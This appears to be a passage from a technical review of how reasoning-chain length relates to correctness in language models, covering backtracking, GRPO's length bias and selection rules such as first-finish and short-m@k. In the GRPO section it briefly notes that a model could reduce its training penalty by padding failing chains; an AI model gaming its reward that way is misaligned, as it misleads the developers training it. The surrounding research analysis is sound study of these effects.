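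The main weakness is that the means and spreads are pooled over questions, so differences in difficulty account for part of the 73%. For example, a single chain from DeepSeek-V3 was right on about 28% of the AIME problems. With *α* at that value, the formula gives about 52% for a chain of 1,400 tokens, yet taking the first of four chains to finish left V3's accuracy at about 28%. To choose among chains for one question, you would need the means and spreads for that question.

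The normal curve is also an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on eight chains for each 2024 AIME problem, and most problems passed, but eight chains are too few to detect anything but large departures from a normal curve. They also found that the upper tail is too heavy for a normal curve, so they did not apply the formula to very long chains.

The formula allows for an exception at the short end. If the lengths of wrong chains vary more than those of correct ones, the probability that a chain is correct peaks at some length and falls on both sides. For R1-Distill-Qwen the peak lies below zero, so shorter chains are always more likely to be correct. For V3 it lies at about 1,400 tokens, and chains much shorter than that are less likely to be correct. A difference in spread could therefore produce a mid-length peak like the one He and colleagues found in small Qwen3 models.

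### Backtracking

A chain may run long because the model keeps dropping one approach and starting another. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often mark such turns, such as "but", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". On the mathematics problems, R1-32B's wrong chains contained an average of 352 of these words, compared with 95 in its correct chains. The gap was smaller for the other three models (269 against 106 for LN-Super-49B, for example), but every model used more of these words in its wrong chains, both on the mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond.

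Longer texts contain more of any common word, so the rate of backtracking words is more informative than the count. R1-32B wrote one every 63 tokens in its wrong chains and one every 117 in its correct chains. LN-Super-49B and QwQ-32B also backtracked at a higher rate in their wrong chains on these problems, but R1-670B's rate was slightly higher in its correct chains.

Wrong chains also tend to contain more backtracking words than correct chains of similar length. Among R1-32B's chains of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, the wrong ones averaged 279 backtracking words and the correct ones 171. LN-Super-49B's wrong chains had more in every length band that allowed a comparison, and QwQ-32B's had more in every band but the longest. For R1-670B, however, the correct chains had more in six of the seven bands. R1-670B was the most accurate of the four models, so backtracking may be a weaker sign of error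 in more accurate models. Each band pools chains from different questions, so some of these differences may come from question difficulty.

Backtracking seems fairly harmless early in a chain, but a chain that is still backtracking near the end is usually wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) locates bursts of backtracking in chains for AIME problems. By one of its definitions of a burst, the first came after about 2,000 words in correct chains and 3,000 in wrong ones, and well over 90% of both had at least one. Correct and wrong chains differed more at the end. In the last stretch of a chain for a 2024 problem, the chance of being in a burst was between 9% and 10% for wrong chains and under 2% for correct ones. This comparison lines chains up by the fraction completed, so the greater length of wrong chains doesn't account for the difference.

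### Failed steps

Counting words is a crude way to detect abandoned work, since "but" has many uses. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured it more directly. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is then

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

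If a chain has 40 steps and 10 of them belong to approaches the model abandoned, its fraction of abandoned steps is 0.25. The label depends on whether the model abandoned a step, not on whether the math was wrong, so a chain with a fraction of zero can still reach a wrong answer.

The data came from ten reasoning models, with 16 chains per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and the GPQA Diamond questions. To compare chains within questions, Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average from each chain's measure and correctness before correlating the two. Shorter chains were more often correct for most models. Chains with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models on both question sets. Wrong chains usually had a larger share of text reviewing earlier steps, but Claude 3.7 was more accurate on mathematics when it reviewed more. The failed-step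 fraction distinguishes checking from giving up better than length does.

In a further test, Feng and colleagues drew 64 chains per question and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy over a random choice by roughly 5 to 13 points, depending on the model. Picking the shortest chain also helped most models, though generally less, but not OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The error bars understate the uncertainty because they come from resampling chains rather than the 30 problems. The test shows that the fraction predicts correctness well, but choosing among finished chains doesn't alter any of them, so it doesn't show causation, although Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence. The method also requires a second model to read every chain.

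Their other experiment altered the chains. They took 80 wrong chains from R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each off just after an abandoned attempt, and had the model generate eight continuations from there. They then repeated this with the attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Abandoned attempt | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
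|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| | last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| | last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the abandoned attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, probably because every new token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has rejected. Replacing the attempt with a summary kept most of the gain in three of the four cases, so the harm seems to come more from the attempt's detailed text than from the information that it failed.

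The experiment has limits as an explanation of the length effect. It used only chains that ended in a wrong answer, leaving out abandoned attempts from which the model recovered, so it probably overestimates the average harm. Even after the deletion, between 64% and 76% of continuations failed, mostly because of earlier steps or the difficulty of the problem.

### Confident and uncertain chains

Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, propose that a reasoning model works in two regimes: a conventional one, in which it is confident and writes a fairly short solution, and an overthinking one, in which it is unsure and keeps writing. On this account, taking the shortest of several chains works because that chain usually comes from the conventional regime.

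Dinardi and colleagues sampled five chains per question from R1, Grok-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, on 400 AIME problems and a set of programming tasks. They placed the boundary between the regimes at the most common chain length, reasoning that overthinking chains make up a growing share beyond it. For R1 on AIME, uncertainty words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" became more frequent with length up to the boundary, where the trend broke. They also compared 500-word blocks from the same position in two parallel solutions. The blocks grew less alike in wording up to the boundary, then stayed about equally different.

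Longer solutions tend to have a higher rate of uncertainty words even when they are correct. In pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, the longer one had the higher rate in 58% to 67% of pairs on AIME and 64% to 68% on the programming tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect is modest, however, and the word list includes "if", "suppose" and "assuming", which are part of ordinary mathematical writing.

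The evidence for two separate regimes is weaker than the evidence for a link between length and uncertainty. Any skewed distribution has a most common length and a long tail, and a trend can flatten in the tail even if the model works the same way throughout. Uncertainty words also track length closely below the boundary, where the model is supposedly confident, and stop doing so above it, which fits the two-regime theory poorly. A gradual version, in which a less certain model tends to write more, would explain most of the same facts. Whichever version is right, the most important finding for selection is that the shortest and longest of R1's five chains had the same most common length, and the shortest ones mainly lacked the long tail. This agrees with the ranking tests, in which avoiding the longest chains accounted for much of the benefit.

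A model's token probabilities are another measure of its certainty, and some selection methods discard chains with low probabilities. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what this filtering detects is the length effect. A length rule should therefore help less when chains are already filtered by confidence.

### A training method that may lengthen wrong answers

Some of the extra length may come from training. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program grades the answer, and the training makes successful text more probable. R1's developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Liu, Chen and colleagues found that GRPO has a bias that favors long wrong answers (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025).

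For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* chains and gives each a reward *R*, typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes each chain's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the chain did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the chain shares this advantage. A positive value makes the tokens more probable in future, and a negative value makes them less so. But GRPO averages over the tokens of each chain, which means dividing by the chain's length |*o<sub>i</sub>*|. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update, the push on a single token is proportional to

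$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Suppose a group has two right chains and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1 and −1, and each pair has one chain of 2,000 tokens and one of 8,000. Each token in the short right chain is reinforced four times as strongly as a token in the long right chain, while each token in the long wrong chain is penalized only a quarter as strongly as a token in the short wrong one. Over many updates, the model learns to be brief when it is right and is under less pressure to be brief when it is wrong. Dinardi and colleagues add that a model that can detect when a solution is failing could reduce its penalty per token by padding the chain.

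Dividing by a constant instead of the chain's own length corrects the bias. Liu and colleagues did this in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by the standard deviation, and used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Chains grew longer under both methods as the model improved, but with GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. On the evaluation questions, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not drop. The same division by length appeared in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older method, so the bias affects those too.

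Other experiments fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy followed the same trends under standard GRPO and its unbiased version, which suggests that the bias affects output length more than how well the model reasons.

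It is less clear whether the bias explains differences between finished models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) attributes the consistent advantage of short chains in models such as R1 to GRPO and similar methods. It contrasts these models with Qwen3-32B, whose developers used a method called GSPO and whose longer chains did better on hard questions. But according to Dinardi and colleagues, GSPO also normalizes by length. And DAPO-32B favored short chains about as much as R1 did, even though its training method was meant to reduce GRPO's bias.

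Shorter chains are also more often correct in models where GRPO can't have directly caused the pattern. R1-Distill-Qwen shows it despite having learned by imitating R1's chains, without reinforcement learning of its own, though it may have picked up the pattern from R1. The two models without reasoning training in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute* were also more accurate in their shorter chains, on both easy and hard questions. GRPO's training bias probably widens a gap that would exist without it.

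### Cause or symptom

These findings support two explanations. Length may cause errors, because each additional step is another chance to go wrong and the growing text distracts the model. Or the model may get stuck for some other reason, often an early mistake, and write more as a result.

Simple arithmetic supports the causal reading. If each step has a 1% risk of a mistake that the model never notices, a 50-step chain has a 61% chance of containing no such mistakes, and a 100-step chain has a 37% chance. This calculation doesn't hold if the extra steps catch mistakes. The deletion experiment by Feng and colleagues is the best direct evidence for the causal reading, because it changed the text and accuracy changed with it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also found that prompting a model to keep thinking lowers accuracy after some initial gains.

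*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) offers further support. In its experiments, instructions to be brief helped large models a great deal and small ones hardly at all. The paper argues that models of both sizes would have responded alike if verbosity were incidental. That doesn't follow, since large models may be better at obeying the instruction, and a request for brevity can change the method a model chooses as well as the length of its answer.

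The most useful experiment for the view that length is a symptom of error, rather than its cause, tests when wrong chains go wrong. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 128 chains per problem from two small models and confirmed that shorter ones were more often correct on individual problems. They then cut wrong chains off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, had the model continue from each cut, and compared its accuracy with a fresh start. For most wrong chains, accuracy had already dropped substantially at the 20% mark. Length had had little chance to do harm by then, so in these cases the trouble began before most of the text was written. Accuracy fell further at the later cuts, perhaps because the accumulating text did more damage, but a drop would also be expected because those cuts are closer to an answer already known to be wrong.

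*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same sequence. Most failures began early, and the wrong chains then continued for many more segments, each plausible on its own and consistent with the original mistake. Most of their extra length came after the failure. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how models infer explanations from evidence, wrong chains contained more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps, but did not show more hedging and backtracking until around the middle.

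An early mistake makes the correct answer unlikely but doesn't determine which wrong answer the model will reach. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) regenerates the later part of a chain and uses the fact that correct chains return to their original answer more often than wrong ones do.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most direct test of whether length itself causes errors. From many chains for the same question, Wang and Reid picked pairs that followed the same plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer chains were only half a percentage point less accurate. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and correctness was −0.252, but it was about zero when the plan was held fixed.

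In five models distilled from R1, the longer chain did about two points better. When it did better, its additional text more often contained checks of the result, whereas restatement alone made no difference. Wang and Reid's pairing excludes long chains that go wrong because the model departs from its plan, so their method misses one way in which length could cause errors. MATH-500 is also fairly easy for reasoning models, and effects could be larger on harder problems.

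The experiments suggest that a longer chain is mostly a symptom of a poor start and, to a smaller extent, a cause of wrong answers. After a poor start, a model writes at length while trying to recover, and the failed attempts left in the text make recovery harder. Carrying out the same plan in more words does almost no harm.

### Choosing a short chain and forcing one

Choosing the shortest chain works whether length causes errors or is only a symptom of the model getting stuck, because shorter chains only need to be correct more often within each question. The shortest chain has had the fewest chances to go wrong in the first case, and is the least likely to have gotten stuck in the second. Forcing a chain to be short is an intervention, so its effect depends on why the chain was long. If it was long because the model was stuck, making it shorter wouldn't fix the underlying problem.

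Picking the shortest of several finished chains can raise accuracy even when stopping a single chain early would lower it. Suppose 60% of a model's chains start well, finish in about 7,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 40% start badly, take about 16,000 tokens and are right 15% of the time. A random chain is then right 60% of the time. If every chain that starts well finishes before every one that starts badly, the shortest of four chains is one that started well 97% of the time, and accuracy rises to 88%. Stopping a single chain at 7,000 tokens would instead lower accuracy to 27%, because about half the chains that start well and all those that start badly would not have reached an answer. Real gains from selection are smaller, because the lengths overlap and on some questions nearly every chain starts badly.

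In Zeng and colleagues' AIME tests, the models' correct chains were shorter than their incorrect ones, yet tight token limits lowered accuracy. This also suggests that being short doesn't itself make a chain correct. A limit can't turn a stuck chain into a good one, and it cuts off sound chains that need more room.

Gentler ways of shortening a chain can still work if they remove only what the model doesn't need. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cites earlier research that found o1-like models had the correct answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, while later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens. Stopping after the first solution would often not reduce accuracy on such questions, but on harder ones it could remove the check that catches a mistake.

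## Taking the first chain to finish

The simplest rule based on chain length is to start several chains for a question and return the answer from the first to finish. Agarwal and colleagues call this First Finish Search, and Hassid and colleagues call it short-1@*k*, where *k* is the number of chains. In some other papers, every chain runs to its end before the shortest is chosen. This returns the same answer but loses the savings from stopping the other chains early, which are the rule's most dependable benefit.

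### Three ways to run it

In the batched form, one copy of the model advances all the chains together:

1. Start *k* chains from the same question.
2. Compute the next-token probabilities for all of them in one pass, and draw one token for each.
3. If one of the draws is the end token, return that chain and stop the others.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the chains reach the token limit.

The chains start together and grow at the same rate, so the first to finish is the shortest. Hassid and colleagues, who count only thinking tokens, stop the other chains as soon as one finishes thinking, then let that one write its answer. If no chain has finished by the limit, the version by Agarwal and colleagues returns the first chain on the list, though a real application would do better to report a failure.

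The asynchronous form runs each chain as a separate job, perhaps on different machines or through a provider's interface, and cancels the rest when one job ends. It is easier to set up, but the first chain to finish may not be the shortest, since a 6,000-token chain on a fast machine can finish before a 5,000-token chain on a slow one. A program can correct for this by letting any chain that is still shorter than the finished one continue until it ends or reaches the same length.

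The third form is for hardware that can run only one chain at a time. Hassid and colleagues let the first chain finish, then cut off each later chain once it grew longer than the shortest so far. This uses more tokens than the batched form, but at small budgets it beat majority voting over chains that were also run one at a time.

If the chains would have lengths *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L<sub>k</sub>* when left to finish, the costs are as follows.

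| Method | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First to finish, in parallel | *k* × the shortest length | the shortest length |
| First to finish, one at a time | sum over *i* of min(*L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L<sub>i</sub>*) | the same sum |
| Majority vote, in parallel | sum of all lengths | the longest length |

Suppose eight chains run in parallel and would finish after 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 thousand tokens, with the answers A, B, B, C, C, C, C and A. When the first chain finishes, the other seven have also written 4,000 tokens each, so the rule returns A after 4,000 sequential tokens and 32,000 in total. A majority vote returns C, with four votes against two each for A and B. It needs all 92,000 tokens, and the user waits for the longest chain to write its 21,000.

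When the chains run one at a time, the total number of tokens generated depends on their order. If the 4,000-token chain comes first, the total is again 32,000. If the chains run in order from longest to shortest, the program never cuts one off and the total is 92,000. The average over all possible orders is about 48,600, and the wait is the time it takes to generate that many tokens in sequence.

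The rule and the vote give different answers here because the rule uses only the shortest chain, so the four chains that agree on C don't affect its choice. Whether that is wise depends on how strongly length predicts correctness for the model.

### Why the wait gets shorter

Adding chains shortens the wait whether or not short chains are more accurate. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single chain ends within *x* tokens. The race is still running at that point only if all *k* chains are longer than *x*, so the probability that it is over is

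$$1 - \bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr)^k$$

For any distribution of lengths, the chance that at least one of *k* chains ends within a given number of tokens rises with *k*. If 20% of chains end within 5,000 tokens, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four does so, and an 83% chance with eight. A majority vote over all *k* chains requires every chain to end, which becomes less likely within a given number of tokens as *k* grows. If 80% of chains end within 15,000 tokens, the chance that all four have ended by then is 41%, and with eight it is 17%.

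Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long*, use a general form of this result to justify starting more chains than they need and stopping once enough have finished. They sampled 64 chains for each of three questions and found that a chain's length was only weakly related to its correctness, but stopping early still saved time. With so weak a relation, the first chain to finish would be about as accurate as one picked at random, and it would arrive sooner.

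Agarwal and colleagues give a formula for how much sooner. If chain lengths follow a normal curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected length of the shortest of *k* chains is

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

The formula is a limit for very large *k*, and the true value approaches it slowly. The formula considerably overstates the saving for the numbers of chains people use. The table shows how many standard deviations below the mean the shortest chain falls on average.

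| Chains | Correct value | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |

In the paper's own measurements for R1-Distill-Qwen with four chains, the shortest averaged 7,800 tokens and the longest 15,700. If chain lengths are normally distributed, the shortest and longest of four are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so one standard deviation is about 3,800 tokens. With a mean of 11,400, the formula predicts that the first chain finishes at 5,000 tokens, but the correct value is about 7,450. For a little over 80 chains, the formula predicts that the first finishes at zero tokens.

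The returns diminish quickly. By the same approximation, going from four chains to eight would bring the first finish down to about 5,900 tokens but raise the total from 29,800 to 47,500, a 20% shorter wait for about 60% more computation. Agarwal and colleagues' claim that the rule never adds overhead compared with a single chain is true only of the wait. In their tests with R1-Distill-Qwen, four chains used 31,300 tokens in total, compared with 11,400 for one.

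Hassid and colleagues compared how quickly an answer came from the first chain to finish and from a majority vote among the same number of chains. With LN-Super-49B, using the first chain took almost 50% less time with five chains and over 55% less with nine. The gap widens partly because the vote gets slower as chains are added.

### Accuracy with four or five chains

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule with four chains per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from their four reasoning models and the average tokens per question, in thousands. The rule did poorly with DeepSeek-V3, their one non-reasoning model. AIME 2025-I and AIME 2025-II are the two exam papers from that year.

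| Model | Method | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025-I | AIME 2025-II | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | single chain | 72.0 | 75.0 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| | majority vote | 73.2 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 42.2 | 13.8 |
| | first to finish | 74.2 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 93.3 | 31.1 | 7.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | single chain | 60.7 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
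| | majority vote | 62.1 | 77.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 15.7 |
| | first to finish | 62.6 | 80.0 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 31.3 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | single chain | – | 79.2 | 60.0 | 69.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| | majority vote | 64.7 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 81.9 | 59.7 | 18.8 |
| | first to finish | 65.2 | 81.2 | 59.9 | 78.0 | 47.2 | 11.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | single chain | 62.9 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| | majority vote | 67.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 93.3 | 58.8 | 18.7 |
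| | first to finish | 67.2 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The rule beat the vote in eight of the 16 comparisons, including all four with R1, and lost the other eight, including all four with Phi-4. It did better against a single chain, with 12 gains, two ties and one loss of a tenth of a point. It also used 21% to 32% fewer total tokens than the vote and gave an answer 37% to 50% sooner.

Most of the differences in accuracy amount to only a few problems. With R1, the rule's lead over the vote on AIME 2024, 86.7% to 83.3%, is one problem out of 30. With R1-Distill-Qwen, the rule's deficit on the second 2025 paper, 46.7% to 60.0%, is two problems out of 15. Over all 60 AIME problems, R1 solved 50 with the rule and 46 with the vote, while Phi-4 solved 46 with the rule and 49 with the vote. These figures can't establish that either method is more accurate, but they suggest that the rule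 saves tokens without a large loss of accuracy.

The paper's text is more favorable to the rule than its tables are. In the text, the rule beats the vote by 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond for Phi-4, but in the table it is half a point behind. The text also has the two tied on AIME 2025-II for the same model, but in the table the rule scores 86.7% and the vote 93.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that stronger models benefit more. They imagine a perfect model that never makes a wrong step, so every chain it finishes is correct and the shortest uses the fewest tokens. As real models approach this ideal, the risk of picking a short wrong chain should shrink. But a perfect model's longer chains would be correct too, so choosing the shortest would save tokens without improving accuracy. The evidence is mainly a comparison of one pair of models, in which R1 gained more than R1-Distill-Qwen, the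 smaller model trained to imitate it.

Dinardi and colleagues ran a larger test, with five chains for each of 400 AIME problems. For their programming tasks, from LiveCodeBench, they could not take a vote because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

| Model | AIME: single | AIME: shortest | AIME: vote | Programming: single | Programming: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
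| Grok-3-mini | 81.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

On AIME, the shortest chain scored 3 to 4 points higher than a single chain and within a point of the vote for all three models. The 60-problem test gave weaker evidence that the two methods perform similarly at this number of chains. However, the AIME problems date from 1983 to 2024 and were all public before these models came out, so memorized solutions may have helped the short chains. The result for Qwen3-32B may also not hold on harder questions, where Agarwal and colleagues later found its short chains much less accurate than its long ones.

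### When a vote overtakes the rule

Comparing the rule and the vote at the same number of chains gives the vote more tokens. Hassid and colleagues also compared them at equal totals, on their 90 mathematics problems and with up to ten chains. With LN-Super-49B, the rule was ahead at every budget, and it reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that the vote needed. For the other three models it led only up to a point:

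| Model | Rule leads up to (total tokens) | Average length of one chain | Budget in full chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 45,000 | 11,218 | 4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 60,000 | 14,685 | 4.1 |
| R1-670B | 100,000 | 18,954 | 5.3 |

The last column divides the budget by the average chain length. The vote overtook the rule when the budget covered about four or five full chains. This makes sense because a vote needs several answers before agreement among them is informative. With only two chains, a vote can't settle a disagreement, so its accuracy is the same as a single chain's.

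The rule's accuracy usually rose as Hassid and colleagues added chains, though more slowly than the vote's. The exception was QwQ-32B, whose accuracy declined slightly. Zeng and colleagues found that adding chains changed the rule's accuracy much less. With two chains, the shortest beat the vote on both AIME and GPQA Diamond for four of their five models, all but the early version of QwQ. With R1-Distill-32b, for example, the shortest chain scored 62.2% on AIME and the vote scored 59.8%. With 16 chains, the vote reached 72.9%, while the shortest chain scored 62.0%.

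The other four models followed the same pattern on AIME. Sampling 16 chains instead of two changed the accuracy of the shortest chain by less than two points for every model, and left it 7 to 14 points behind the vote. The rule saves tokens by stopping early, but that can't make up for this gap, since spending those tokens on more chains would have barely improved accuracy.

The two studies differ less than they seem to. The R1-32B that Hassid and colleagues tested is the same R1-Distill model, and its gain from taking the shortest chain was only about one and a half standard errors. A small true gain would fit both results. Zeng and colleagues did not test LN-Super-49B, whose gain was more than three times as large.

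Whether the shortest chain beats the vote depends on the task as well as the model. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, drew 32 chains per question from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further trained with GRPO, and scored only questions with both right and wrong chains. On the word problems of GSM8K, the shortest chain was right 69.9% of the time and the vote 75.4%. On Countdown, where the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target, the shortest chain was right 86.9% of the time and the vote 75.3%.

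Two features of Countdown probably favor choosing the shortest chain. The model can check a candidate expression with simple arithmetic, so a chain that stops early has often reached a solution, while a failing one continues. A correct solution can also take several forms, which may split the vote. A second model that Korman trained to judge the chains did better than either method, at 96.9%.

One short chain is therefore enough when the alternative is a single chain or a vote among two to four, provided the model's shortest chains are at least as accurate as randomly chosen ones in a ranking test on similar questions. It also makes sense when the user can't wait for the slowest chain. When there is enough compute for five or more full chains and a program can compare their answers, a vote is usually more accurate, and it can be among several short chains.

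### Open-ended answers, early stops and cancelled chains

The rule doesn't require comparing answers, so it can also be used to select programs, proofs or essays, though the evidence for this use is thin. In the programming test by Dinardi and colleagues, choosing the shortest chain raised the score by 2.7 points with R1 and 0.9 with Qwen3-32B, but lowered it by 0.3 with Grok-3-mini. A shorter essay may be less thorough, so for essays it is safer to count only the thinking tokens, the measure Hassid and colleagues use.

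A more serious danger is a chain that stops too early. A refusal, a blind guess or an empty answer takes few tokens, so it finishes first. The rule filters out chains stuck in repetition because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, they rarely finish first, but it doesn't protect against chains that stop too early. Sampling more chains makes this problem worse. If 2% of chains stop too early, the chance that at least one does is about 8% with four chains and 28% with 16.

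In a majority vote, the other chains would normally outvote a single bad one. The first-finish rule needs a check, such as requiring the answer to be a number in the right range or a program that passes the example tests in the question. If the first chain fails the check, the others continue until one passes. The check takes almost no compute, but it can't catch a guess that looks like a proper answer.

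Cancelled chains also cost money. In the eight-chain example, the seven cancelled chains account for 28,000 of the 32,000 tokens. The bill can be higher if the provider doesn't support cancellation. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among those where closing the connection stops both the processing and the billing. Its list of providers without this feature includes Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock. The customer pays for the complete response with those providers, and with any request that doesn't stream its output as the model writes it.

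If cancellation didn't work, the eight chains would generate the full 92,000 tokens. The user would still have answer A after 4,000 tokens, but the run would use as many tokens as a majority vote. The only reason to ignore the other seven answers would then be to avoid waiting for them.

On a shared server, the wait may fall by less than the sequential token count does. Each running chain takes up memory and a place in the batch, so eight chains for one user can leave other users in a queue. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* treats this as one of the two main obstacles to parallel sampling, and its system uses a second model to drop weak chains early. In the example, the rule uses 32,000 tokens per question, while a single chain averages 11,500. A server at full capacity could therefore answer only about a third as many questions, and users could spend more time in the queue than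 the rule saves them.

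## Voting among the shortest chains

The first-finish rule takes its answer from one chain, while a full majority vote has to wait for the slowest chain. A compromise is to hold the vote among the first few chains to finish. Another option is to let every chain vote but give a higher score to answers with shorter chains. Dropping the long chains saves tokens and can overturn a majority, whereas the best-known formula for scoring answers by length rarely does more than break ties.

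### How short-m@k works

Hassid and colleagues call their rule short-*m*@*k*. It starts *k* chains at once, stops all of them when *m* have finished thinking, and returns the answer that most of those *m* chains reached. If answers tie, it returns the one with the shortest chain. With the lengths sorted so that *L*<sub>(1)</sub> is the shortest, the costs are

$$\text{total} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{(i)} + (k-m)\,L_{(m)}, \qquad \text{sequential} = L_{(m)}$$

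The second part of the total covers the chains that the rule cuts off, each of which is then as long as the *m*-th chain to finish. Setting *m* to 1 gives the first-finish rule, and setting it to *k* gives a majority vote over all the chains.

In the earlier example, the eight chains would finish after 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 thousand tokens, with the answers A, B, B, C, C, C, C and A.

| *m* | Votes | Answer | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
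|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1 | A | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | A 1, B 2 | B | 52,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | A 1, B 2, C 2 | B | 74,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 | A 1, B 2, C 3 | C | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 8 | A 2, B 2, C 4 | C | 92,000 | 21,000 |

On the same chains, the first-finish rule returns A, short-3@8 returns B and the full vote returns C. With *m* = 5, B and C have two votes each, and B wins the tie because its shortest chain has 6,000 tokens and C's has 9,000.

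With *m* = 2, waiting for the second chain never changes the result, because the two chains either agree or tie, and the tie rule picks the shorter one's answer. With *m* = 3, the first chain's answer wins unless the second and third agree on a different one. A program can therefore stop as soon as the first two agree, though the published rule still requires the third chain.

Whether two later chains should overrule the first depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Suppose that each of the three chains is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that two wrong chains share the same wrong answer with probability *c*. Overruling helps when the first chain is wrong and the other two are right. It hurts when the first is right and the other two share a mistake. Compared with taking the first chain alone, the net gain in accuracy is

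$$(1-p)\,p^2 - p\,(1-p)^2 c = p(1-p)\bigl[\,p - (1-p)\,c\,\bigr]$$

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Althoubi measured *c* for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and found 0.26 on AIME and 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options. By this formula, a vote among three helps on AIME problems that the model gets right more than about 21% of the time and on GPQA questions that it gets right more than about 44% of the time. For a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the gain would be about 12 points using the AIME value of *c* and 7 using the GPQA value. These numbers are rough, since *c* varies between questions and the first chain is often somewhat more likely to be right than the next two.

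Turning on reasoning mode raised *c* in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons (two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks). Agreement between two chains from a reasoning model is therefore weaker evidence than its accuracy would suggest, especially on multiple-choice questions.

A vote among three also gives some protection against chains that stop too early. If 2% of chains do, a sample of eight will contain at least one of them 15% of the time, but two or more only 1% of the time. However, a blank answer that finishes first still wins if the next two chains disagree, so it is better to reject invalid answers and wait for three valid ones.

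### Three chains against a full vote

Hassid and colleagues tested *m* = 3 with *k* up to ten on their 90 mathematics problems. They sampled 20 chains for each problem and averaged the results over every possible selection of *k* chains. At the same number of chains, short-3@*k* was more accurate than a plain vote for nearly every model and value of *k*. With R1-670B, the accuracy of short-3@*k* came close to coverage, so no other way of choosing among those chains could have done much better.

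It also beat the vote at every token budget, for all four main models and for the two smaller ones. The lead was about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 total tokens and about 4 points for R1-670B at 100,000. By contrast, the first-finish rule fell behind the vote at larger budgets for three of the four main models.

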